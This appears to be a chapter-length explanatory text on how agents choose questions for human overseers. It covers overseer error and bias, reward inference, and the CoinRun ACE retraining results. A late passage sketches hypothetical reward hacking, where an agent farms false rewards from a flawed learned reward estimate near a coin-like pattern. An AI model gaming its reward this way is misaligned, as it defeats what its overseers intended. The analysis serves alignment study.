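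Suppose a warehouse robot can cut through a work area (10 seconds), clip its corner (12 seconds) or go around it (20 seconds). A route's total penalty is its time in seconds plus a disturbance penalty for disrupting the workers, which is half as large for clipping the corner as for cutting through. The candidate reward functions differ only in the size of the disturbance penalty.

| Two candidate penalties | Best routes | Regret in each direction | Sum |
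|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | shortcut, detour | 40/20 and 20/10 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 30 | corner, detour | 27/20 and 20/17 | 2.53 |
| 0 and 10 | shortcut, corner | 20/17 and 12/10 | 2.38 |
| 30 and 40 | detour, detour | 20/20 and 20/20 | 2.00 |

The robot asks about the shortcut and the detour, where a wrong guess would matter most. It doesn't need to ask whether the penalty is 30 or 40, because it would go around the work area either way. A method that tries to learn the weights themselves could use up questions on that distinction.

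People make mistakes, so the full method does not discard a candidate after one unfavourable answer. It assumes that each answer is right with probability 0.85 and updates the probability of every candidate accordingly. It then multiplies the symmetric regret by the current probabilities of the two candidates:

$$P(w^P\mid U)\,P(w^Q\mid U)\,\big[r(w^P,w^Q)+r(w^Q,w^P)\big]$$

where $U$ stands for all the answers so far. A pair scores high only if the two candidates are both still plausible and a mix-up between them would be expensive. After a fixed number of questions, the robot takes the path that is best under the average of the weights.

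Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with a method that picks questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In tests with simulated users, they measured how much worse the learned path was than the best one. On a simple driving task, the two methods did about equally well after ten questions. With more features, maximum regret did better. Three quarters of its runs were very close to the best path after eight questions. The other method had a median error of about 5% after ten, and some runs were as much as 20% off. On the robot with marked areas, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. The other method still had an average error of about 15% after eight, although its median error had reached zero.

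The maximum-regret questions were also easier for the simulated users to answer correctly, because a user is less likely to confuse two options that differ a lot. On the simple driving task, their average chance of picking the better path was 0.94, against 0.84 for the other method. On the harder one it was 0.96 against 0.92, and on the robot with marked areas it was 0.99 for both methods. In the formula for the simulated users, the chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two paths score the same, 73% when they are one point apart and 95% when they are three points apart.

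The experiment's conclusion was partly built in, because its simulated users followed a formula that makes large differences easy to judge. Real people probably behave this way too, up to a point. But a monster in one picture can affect the overseer's choice more than a large difference in score, and two outcomes with very different scores can look the same to the overseer. Wilde and colleagues list a study with real users as future work.

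One way to apply the approach to CoinRun is to show the overseer what an agent trained on each candidate would do in the same carefully chosen level. A random level would often fail to distinguish the candidates, because the standard agent often runs into the coin by accident, which ends the level, and its path then looks much like that of an agent pursuing the coin.

### Examples that never happened

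ACE could show only what the agent had saved from 50 levels, and those frames might not include a clean pair like B and C. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this limit by making up the examples. The paper illustrates why this helps with a runaway train that can stay on its track or switch to another. One candidate reward function depends only on the number of people harmed, and the other forbids actively harming anyone. The two agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the train's current track has fewer people on it. They disagree only when both tracks have people and the current track has more, which is rare in ordinary data.

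Their method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The agent first explores without supervision and uses the data to train a model of which situations occur and how actions change them. It then searches that model for a sequence of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how useful the example would be, $p(\tau)$ is how likely it is under the model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between usefulness and realism. The user labels each step of the sequence as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average is the reward function. The agent repeats this until the user is satisfied, and only then starts to act on what it has learned.

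ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, and makes one example with each:

1. Maximum disagreement between the networks. This is close to the score-difference rule, with the networks as candidates.
2. Maximum predicted reward. The user sees what the current reward function likes best, and can object if it is wrong.
3. Minimum predicted reward. The user can check whether the function has the right idea of what is unsafe.
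4. Maximum novelty, measured by distance from the examples already labelled.

The second type, the highest-scoring example, can show the overseer a mistake that every candidate shares. The score-difference rule won't find such a mistake, and neither will any other search for disagreement, because the candidates agree on it. So an example that is useless for choosing between two candidates may still help the overseer see that neither is right.

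This happened in one of the experiments, where an agent on a flat square had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The labelled data showed it starting in the lower left and finding the goal further up and to the right. The first reward-maximising examples put the agent in the upper right corner, well past the goal. The learned reward function favoured something like "keep going up and to the right", similar to the failure in CoinRun. Once the user labelled that corner as neutral, the mistake disappeared.

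Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that show the overseer only events that occur in training. After training, they started the agent in the opposite corner, near the trap. The ReQueST agent had never entered the trap during training, but ReQueST recognised every unsafe state and the agent avoided the trap. The other methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In this task, as well as in a digit-recognition task and a car-racing game, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the alternatives.

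The comparison somewhat favors ReQueST. In the navigation and digit tasks, the experimenters deliberately made the test situations very different from the training situations, which is where invented examples should help most. When the two were the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. A program with access to the true reward function supplied all the labels, so the results measure how informative the examples were, not whether people could understand them.

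Finding examples the overseer can understand may well be the harder part. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible sequences even with a high value of $\lambda$. The experimenters had to start each sequence from a real situation and restrict it further, and the most realistic setting gave the best results. They used no realism penalty in the navigation task, but there each example was just a position on a map.

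### Images, trajectories and words

An overseer can judge a still image quickly, and one is enough if the reward depends only on what the image shows. But a picture of the character at the right wall doesn't show whether it will stop there, keep going or turn back for the coin. ACE's candidates score two frames and an action, so a single frame gives the overseer less information than the candidates use.

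A trajectory fills this gap. The examples in ReQueST's racing game last 50 steps, and Wilde and colleagues' driving examples show a car's whole path around another vehicle. But longer examples take longer to judge and contain more incidental differences that can sway the overseer. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully evaluate behaviour in tasks with very long-term consequences, such as managing a public transit system.

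A verbal description can leave out all irrelevant detail. Barnaby and colleagues asked 18 computer science students to choose between descriptions of what a program should do in some questions, and to work out the correct result for a specific table, data file or photo in others.

| Task | Correct, choosing a description | Correct, labelling an example | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 and 98.8 |
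| Changing data files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 and 70.5 |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 and 38.6 |
| Searching photos | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 and 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 and 55.9 |

The descriptions were clearly more reliable, especially for photos, where students often overlooked or misidentified objects. But unlike the other format, the descriptions both used words and came with a short list of answers, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. It also did not test the CoinRun format, in which the overseer chooses between two finished pictures and has nothing to label. That format might do nearly as well as words.

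Descriptions are harder to produce for learned reward functions. Socrates works with programs made from named parts, such as "face" and "smiling", so it can calculate exactly when two programs differ. A language model then puts the question into plain English. A neural network has no part named "coin", so someone would have to look at examples and decide that R1 means "get the coin". If they were wrong, the overseer would approve a description that doesn't match the reward function. Showing the examples next to the description would at least give the overseer a chance to notice the mistake.

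For computer code, a description can also cover details that the request left open. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) proposes listing, in high-level terms, how a generated program handles those details, such as whether it installs extra software or who will own a file. The user then only needs to check those choices.

### Choosing questions for language-model agents

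A request to a language model often has several readings, which the model can treat as candidates. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model write a set of different solutions and a handful of possible questions. The model then works out which answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that splits the solutions most evenly. With 20 solutions, a question that divides them 10 to 10 is better than one that divides them 18 to 2.

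When the task was to write a program, the questions were test cases. The user either confirmed or rejected a proposed result, or gave the correct result for a given input. In the experiment, the correct program supplied all the answers in place of a user. Questions chosen by the even-split rule led to more accurate programs than questions the model came up with without the rule, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. Giving the correct result was more informative than a yes or no, but it would be more work for a person.

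In a guessing game about animals, the rule worked better when the model treated its solutions as equally likely than when it weighted them by its own probabilities. The model's estimate of what people usually want was a poor guide to what this user wanted. If an agent ranked R0 and R1 by how easily it had learned them, that ranking could also be a poor guide to what the overseer wants.

A question can split the possibilities evenly and still not be useful. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether the user wants dairy milk in an omelette, or which of two plate colours they prefer. Both questions may split the possibilities evenly. But if only one plate is clean, the user's colour preference can't change which plate the robot uses, just as it made no difference whether the warehouse penalty was 30 or 40.

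Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent called REVOIR around this point. For each question it could ask, REVOIR simulates the possible answers, works out what it would do after each, and estimates how much asking would improve the result. On ambiguous questions, a version that only tried to reduce uncertainty reached similar accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini, but it and another uncertainty-based method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

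Another approach is to train a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded each question by how much its answer raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. In customer-service tasks this raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps. Rewarding questions that another language model rated as good worked less well. It helped on the retail tasks used in training, but on airline tasks success fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, below the rate with no questions.

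Deng and colleagues also had to make their simulated user less helpful, because it tended to reveal the goal even when the question was vague. The model could therefore earn a high reward without learning to ask specific questions. The same problem probably arises with human overseers, since a cooperative person may volunteer the missing information and make a bad question look good.

These methods are of little use if the model cannot detect when a request has more than one reading. According to *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a system called ClarifyGPT samples several programs and labels the request ambiguous if they behave differently. But Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model can also produce different programs because the task is hard for it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that only about half of the code requirements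 that models labeled ambiguous were in fact ambiguous, and that the models struggled to locate the ambiguous part.

Agents also sometimes fail to ask when they should. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes tests that replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let agents ask about it. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and proceeded anyway. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as they put more effort into reasoning.

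## How much one answer settles

Armstrong and colleagues write that the CoinRun agent learns which reward function is correct from a "single bit of information". That holds if R0 and R1 were equally likely beforehand, one of them is the intended reward function, and the overseer makes no mistakes. Otherwise the agent learns less from the same answer, and may learn something false.

### Counting in bits

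The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy of the set is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If the agent gives two candidates a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. A reliable answer reduces this to zero, so it provides 1 bit of information. If the agent already gives R0 a probability of 80%, the entropy is only 0.72 bits. A reliable answer still settles which candidate is correct, but it removes less uncertainty.

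A two-way answer carries at most 1 bit on average. The entropy of $n$ equally likely candidates is $\log_2 n$ bits, so the agent needs at least $\log_2 n$ two-way answers to single one out. For eight candidates, that is three answers, which reduce the set to four, then two, then one. The agent reaches this minimum only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. If it asks about one candidate at a time, it may need seven questions to find the right one among eight.

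CoinRun arguably needs 2 bits, because four candidates (R0, R1, "both together" and "either") fit the labelled levels. Two yes-or-no questions would distinguish them: whether a character deserves a reward at the right end when the coin is elsewhere, and whether it deserves one at a coin in the middle of the level. Choosing between two pictures merges these questions into one.

Even 2 bits is a tiny fraction of the information in a reward function that can score any frame of the game. The agent gets nearly all of that information from its data.

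### Mistakes and repeated questions

Suppose the overseer has an error rate of 10%. An overseer who wants R1 then picks it 90% of the time, and one who wants R0 picks R1 by mistake 10% of the time. An answer for R1 is therefore nine times as likely if R1 is the intended reward function. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by this factor:

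| Belief before the answer | Answer | New odds, R1 to R0 | Belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 50%, R1 50% | R1 | 1:1 × 9 = 9:1 | R1 90% |
| R0 80%, R1 20% | R1 | 1:4 × 9 = 9:4 | R1 69% |
| R0 80%, R1 20% | R0 | 1:4 ÷ 9 = 1:36 | R0 97% |

In the first row, the answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, so it provides about 0.53 bits of information. An overseer who is right nine times out of ten therefore provides about half as much information as one who is always right.

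The obvious remedy is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose each overseer errs independently 10% of the time. With three overseers, the majority is wrong if exactly two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or if all three do, which has a probability of 0.001, for a total of 2.8%. With five, the probabilities of three, four and five errors are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

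A simple majority ignores how strongly the overseers agree. Three matching answers give odds of 729 to 1, while a two-to-one split gives only 9 to 1, the same as a single answer, because two of the answers cancel. The agent would do better to keep asking until one candidate leads by two answers. This takes 2.4 questions on average and gives the wrong result 1.2% of the time, so it needs fewer questions and makes fewer errors than a fixed panel of three.

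All of this assumes that overseers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 5% of questions contain a picture that misleads every overseer, such as one of a monster standing next to the coin. On the rest, each overseer errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so a single overseer's overall error rate is still 10%.

| Overseers | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, half the mistakes shared |
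|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The last column never falls below 5%, however many people the developers ask. After five matching answers, an agent that assumes the answers are independent is also far too confident, putting the odds at 59,049 to 1 when they are about 14.5 to 1. Moving the monster to the other picture would help more than adding a sixth overseer.

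If most people make the same mistake, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one person's answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 75% of people make such a mistake, the majority answer is wrong 84% of the time with three people and 90% of the time with five.

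Horter and colleagues trained language models on choices in which biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one. They had a second language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and gave the suspicious ones less weight. The trained models were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers. However, the researchers generated the biased choices themselves, and on the larger of their two data sets they needed a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model's estimates where they pointed the wrong way. The method also can't reverse an answer, only reduce its weight, so an agent that has asked a single question and discounts the answer knows little more than it did before asking.

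### When close options cause more errors

A fixed error rate is unrealistic, because close options are easier to confuse. The usual model of this is the noisy-choice model, which the simulated users in the maximum-regret experiments also followed. An overseer whose reward function is $r$ picks option A over option B with probability

$$P(A\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)}+e^{\beta r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[r(A)-r(B)]}}$$

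The reliability parameter β is zero for someone who answers at random and grows without limit as the person's error rate approaches zero. With β = 2.2, an overseer errs 25% of the time when the options are half a point apart, 10% when they are one point apart and only 1.2% when they are two points apart.

Developers can't estimate β from the answers alone, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward function, one the experimenters already know. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by telling people which reward function to act on and measuring how well they did.

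An agent that sets β too high trusts the overseer's answers too much, including mistaken ones. Suppose it gives R0 a probability of 80%, the two pictures are one point apart, and the true β is 1, so the overseer is right 73% of the time. An answer for R1 should raise the probability of R1 from 20% to about 40%, so R0 remains more likely. If the agent assumes that β is 5, it takes the overseer to be right 99.3% of the time and raises the probability of R1 to 97%, which the evidence is too weak to justify.

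Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount $d$, the model assigns that pick a probability of at most $e^{-\beta d}$ under the true reward function. The higher the assumed β, the closer a single mistake comes to ruling out the true reward function. Setting β too low is less harmful. If the human never errs, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low β only makes the agent slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

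In a study with seven people playing a small navigation game, estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for two-way comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. In simulation, comparisons carried more information than demonstrations when the simulated human was very unreliable, even with the same β for both. Estimating β also partly made up for some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not for optimism.

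The noisy-choice model treats an error on an easy question as almost impossible, but a person can press the wrong button on any question. The survey describes an alternative in which the labeller follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Even the easiest question then has an error rate of 5%, so no single answer can change the odds by more than a factor of 19. That limit is probably sensible for an agent that is about to retrain itself on a single answer.

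### A written reward function as an answer

A developer who writes a reward function by hand also chooses one, but from a far larger set. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that choice as evidence about what the developer wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that took her reward function literally might later drive through lava.

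The method rests on the assumption that Alice probably wrote a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote and $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants. Let $\xi$ be a path that the robot would take in the training environment under $\tilde w$, with features $\phi(\xi)$. Then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

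The noisy-choice model applies again, but the options are now whole reward functions. The value of each is the true reward of the behaviour it leads to. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for every possible $w^*$. Since no path in the training environment crosses lava, weights that penalise lava and weights that ignore it explain Alice's choice equally well, so the robot remains unsure which are correct.

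The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. Suppose a developer who wants the character to get the coin writes down R0. On the training levels, R0 and R1 lead to the same behaviour, so the developer was about equally likely to write either. An agent that started at even odds between the two therefore stays at even odds after seeing the developer's choice.

In the experiments, the training map had no lava and 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that combined this inference with cautious planning entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward function, even when they saw only raw sensor readings, with no feature that stood for lava. But caution also keeps a robot away from good things it hasn't seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use the remaining uncertainty to ask the designer more questions. They also noted that their error model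 treats mistakes as independent and leaves out systematic bias.

### Choosing from a small set of reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. In each, the designer picks the best of a small set of reward functions, usually by looking at the behaviour each would produce.

Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid an overnight leg. Three flights are available:

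| Fare | Stop | Overnight leg | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| \$7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| \$8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice first tells the program to minimise the fare, and it picks the \$6 flight. When she adds a penalty of 5 for stops, it picks the \$7 flight, and she thinks she is done. But she has forgotten about overnight legs, so the program may buy a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want next time. Inverse Reward Design can't infer that she dislikes overnight legs, because it learns from her final reward function only that the \$7 flight is the best of the three.

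The active method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the fare and ranks the \$6 flight first. The other also penalises overnight legs and ranks the \$8 flight first. The question works because neither function puts the flight she wants first. Both of their top flights have a stop, so her choice depends only on whether avoiding an overnight leg is worth \$2 to her. It is, so she picks the second reward function.

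How much the program should learn from this depends on β. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: Alice would pay \$3 to avoid an overnight leg, or she doesn't mind one. In the first case she prefers the \$8 flight by \$1, and with β = 0.5 she picks it 62% of the time. In the second case she prefers the \$6 flight by \$2, and picks the \$8 flight 27% of the time. Her choice of the \$8 flight therefore raises the probability of the first case from 50% to 70%.

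To choose a question, the method computes the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\mathcal{H}[w\mid\tilde{\mathcal R}_t,\mathcal D_t]-\mathbb{E}_{P(r^*\mid\mathcal D_t)}\,\mathcal{H}[w\mid\tilde{\mathcal R}_t,r^*]$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal R}_t$ is the set of options in question $t$, $\mathcal D_t$ is the record of earlier questions and answers, $w$ is the designer's answer, and $r^*$ is the true reward function. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the true reward function, which comes only from the designer's random error. For the overseer with a 10% error rate, the formula gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, as before. For the question about the \$6 and \$8 flights, it gives 0.99 − 0.90, or about 0.09 bits, because at β = 0.5 Alice is rather careless about a dollar or two.

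The second term keeps the program from wasting questions. If two options are equally good under every possible reward function, the human is equally likely to choose either one. Both terms are then one bit, so the gain is zero. A choice between the \$6 and \$7 flights would also teach the program nothing about overnight legs. Both flights have one, so Alice prefers the \$7 flight by \$4 whether she minds them or not.

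Checking every possible set of options would take too long, so Mindermann and colleagues build each set one reward function at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain the most. They tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid where an agent has to stay near "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. Most tests started with one million possible reward functions, all equally likely. That is about 20 bits of uncertainty, so finding the right one would take at least 20 two-way questions, even with flawless answers. Each experiment ran for 20 questions, and in the test of selection methods each question had five options, so one answer could carry up to 2.3 bits.

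Questions chosen this way led to much better behaviour in new environments than random questions or full Inverse Reward Design, in which the designer picks from all the available reward functions at once. They also did as well as the best of 10,000 randomly generated questions.

A separate test limited the possible reward functions to 10,000 and compared random questions of different sizes with repeated rounds of full Inverse Reward Design. Larger questions did better at first, but small ones overtook the full version after as few as five answers. This is because, as in the flight example, a designer who can pick from everything keeps picking something close to the best, so the agent never learns how the designer would rank the rest. With ten reward functions and a perfect designer, naming the best has ten possible outcomes, or 3.3 bits. Comparing them in pairs can reveal the full ranking,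 which has about 3.6 million possible outcomes, or 22 bits.

A program simulated all the human answers with the noisy-choice formula, using β = 0.5, the same value that the agent assumed. The agent therefore never misjudged how reliable the answers were, an advantage that a real agent wouldn't have. The paper also notes that two poor options can be hard to compare if each is better in some respects. In an alternative it describes, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed.

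A few answers about several environments may also be more useful than many answers about one. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, reimplemented the method in a single grid. The agent performed almost perfectly after about 50 questions, but it never identified the exact reward function. When simulated designers answered the same question separately in each of ten grids, ten answers were enough. For CoinRun, this suggests showing the overseer two or three different levels before asking about the same level again.

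### Answers that narrow down a range of weights

If the candidates differ in a weight that can take any value, no finite number of two-way answers singles out one reward function. The method in Shi and Knox (2026), *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, therefore returns a region of weights that agree with every answer so far. Each question compares two made-up outcomes whose features differ by a vector $q$, and the answer, $s = 1$ or $s = -1$, rules out all weights $w$ for which $s\,q^\top w<0$. The method picks questions for which the boundary $q^\top w = 0$ passes through the centre of the remaining region.

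When only one weight is unknown, each answer halves the range of values it could have. Suppose avoiding an overnight leg is worth \$3 to Alice, but the program starts with only a range of \$0 to \$10.

| Question | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay \$5? | no | \$0 to \$5 |
| Would you pay \$2.50? | yes | \$2.50 to \$5 |
| Would you pay \$3.75? | no | \$2.50 to \$3.75 |

Seven answers would leave a range of about 8 cents. With $n$ weights, the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to $n$ and with the logarithm of the precision, so ten times the precision takes just a few more questions per weight.

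The method is fragile because it treats every answer as certain. If Alice mistakenly answers the first question by saying that she would pay \$5, the range becomes \$5 to \$10, which excludes the true value. She then answers "no" to every later question, and the range shrinks towards \$5. Her answers can never conflict, because each question concerns something still open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but conflicting answers would reveal a mistake. Here the only hint is a suspiciously long run of answers in the same direction. An agent can recover if it keeps probabilities over the possible values or occasionally repeats an old question. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real people.

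### When neither option is right

A person can choose correctly from the available options and still mislead the agent. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

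In the noisy-choice model, the probability of a pick depends on the other options:

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the reward function and $C$ for the choice set, meaning everything the person could have picked. The error arises when the agent puts a different set into the formula from the one the person chose from.

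Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in small grids with lava and a goal. A simulated human demonstrated the best path in their set, and the robot made its inference with the wrong set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Each row covers 24 cases:

| The robot's mistake | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| The sets overlap, and both contain the best path | −0.001 | 1.17 |
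| The robot adds paths the human lacked, including the best one | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| The sets overlap, and only the robot's contains the best path | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The rare disasters in the last row happen when the human's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes the human had. Suppose a human can choose only between two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the other bad path and contains several shorter paths with less lava, the robot concludes that the human wants long paths with a lot of lava, which is the opposite of the truth. When the robot's set includes every option the human had, it contains at least one worse path, and the error is milder. The paper therefore suggests assuming too many options rather than too few.

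An agent that shows the overseer two pictures has the advantage of knowing exactly what the options were. It should infer only that the chosen picture is better than the other one. It makes a mistake if it treats the choice as the overseer's favourite among all possible outcomes. It also goes wrong if its candidate set lacks the intended goal, because it then has to divide all the probability between R0 and R1.

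Suppose an overseer wants the character to reach the coin and the right end together, and the agent gives this combined goal a probability of 10%, and R0 and R1 45% each. Neither picture B (the right wall without the coin) nor picture C (a coin in mid-level) shows what the overseer wants, so they pick one at random. Either pick is as likely under the combined goal as it is on average under R0 and R1, so the combined goal stays at 10%, while whichever of R0 and R1 matches the pick rises to almost 90%. Asking more overseers might expose the problem, since five people picking at random would all agree only about 6% of the time. But if C contains a monster, they may all pick B for that reason.

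A "neither" option gives such an overseer a way to object. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add it to the noisy-choice model by measuring every reward from the point at which an option becomes acceptable. "Neither" then has a reward of zero, and the probability of picking option $i$ out of $J$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for "neither". Suppose an acceptable picture scores 2 and an unacceptable one −2. Someone with the combined goal then answers "neither" 79% of the time, and someone with R0 or R1 does so 12% of the time. One "neither" raises the probability of the combined goal from 10% to 43%, and a second independent one raises it to 83%. A "neither" answer also places every option shown below the acceptable level.

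Rho and Lee tested the idea on a language model that writes several responses, from which a learned reward function selects the best. Without a standard for what is acceptable, the system always returns a response, and it returned more than twice as many unacceptable ones when choosing from 32 responses as when it had only 1. Training the reward function with the extra option, and rejecting responses that scored below a threshold, reduced these failures by 70%. The task was fairly simple and based on the sentiment of film reviews.

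The "neither" option needs a clear rule, or overseers may use it to skip hard questions. Under the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human choices between language-model responses, annotators can answer "neither response is valid" only when both are so bad that naming a winner is pointless. If both responses follow the request without a critical error, annotators have to pick one. In CoinRun, the rule might be to answer "neither" only if the agent would have failed in both pictures. The agent should probably also offer "both" for overseers who like the two pictures equally.

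If the human answers "neither", the agent still doesn't know which goal is missing from its candidates. It has to form new ones, which may require different unlabelled data or a human's description of what was wrong with the pictures.

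## Training on the chosen reward function: the CoinRun results

After the overseer picks R1, the agent needs more training because it learned its policy on levels where R0 and R1 give the same rewards. Armstrong and colleagues trained it for another 100,000 time steps on unlabelled levels with R1 as the reward function, a two-thousandth of the 200 million steps used to train the standard agent. This may have been enough because the agent had already practised jumping and avoiding lava on the labelled levels, and mainly had to learn where to go.

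### An estimate in place of the true reward

In ordinary training, the game gives the agent a reward when its character touches the coin. In retraining, a learned function takes two frames and an action and estimates whether to give a reward. If the function misses a coin the agent has touched, the agent gets no reward and learns more slowly. If it rewards something other than a coin, the agent may learn to pursue that instead.

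Even an accurate estimate can give many false rewards, because very few frames show the character at the coin, perhaps one in a level that lasts 300 steps. An estimate that wrongly rewards 1% of the other frames would give about three false rewards for every true one.

False rewards scattered at random mostly add noise, but a false reward that the agent can collect repeatedly is more dangerous. Suppose the estimate gives 0.05 points for every step that the character spends next to a background pattern that looks a little like a coin. Getting the coin after 50 steps earns 1 point and ends the level, while standing next to the pattern for the remaining 950 steps earns 47.5 points. With enough training, the agent would learn to stand next to the pattern instead of getting the coin. Retraining can therefore replace the original failure with reward hacking.

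One safeguard is to give at most one reward per level. The true reward function already works this way, but two frames don't show whether the character has been somewhere before. Armstrong and colleagues don't mention this safeguard, and it would be incomplete, because a single false reward near the start can still be more attractive than a coin at the far end.

The overseer's choice doesn't protect against such errors, because the overseer approves only a picture, while the agent trains on the whole reward function. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that candidates can learn to disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. Such a candidate might score the picture of the coin highly for the wrong reason.

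The agent probably had little time to discover such tricks in 100,000 steps. The final test also counted real coins, so an agent that had learned to exploit the estimate would have scored badly.

### The success rates

Armstrong and colleagues tested the retrained agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random. They also tested a "prudent" agent, which maximised the average of R0 and R1 and so needed no answer from a human.

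| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with R1 selected | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes the last result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This is the ratio of the two agents' margins above the baseline (16.20 ÷ 3.63, or about 4.5), not of the coins they got. The ACE agent got about 21% more coins than the standard agent, and missed the coin in 28.30% of levels instead of 40.87%.

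The ratio is also very sensitive to the baseline. With the same two agents, it would have been 2.4 if the crude right-moving policy had scored 50%, and 12 if that policy had scored 58%. The standard agent is probably a better measure of how many coins a character gets by accident, because it also seems to ignore the coin and is much better at staying alive. The ACE agent's gain of 12.57 percentage points over the standard agent is therefore more useful than the ratio.

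Half of that gain did not depend on the human choice. The prudent agent was already 6.29 points above the standard agent, and selecting R1 added another 6.28.

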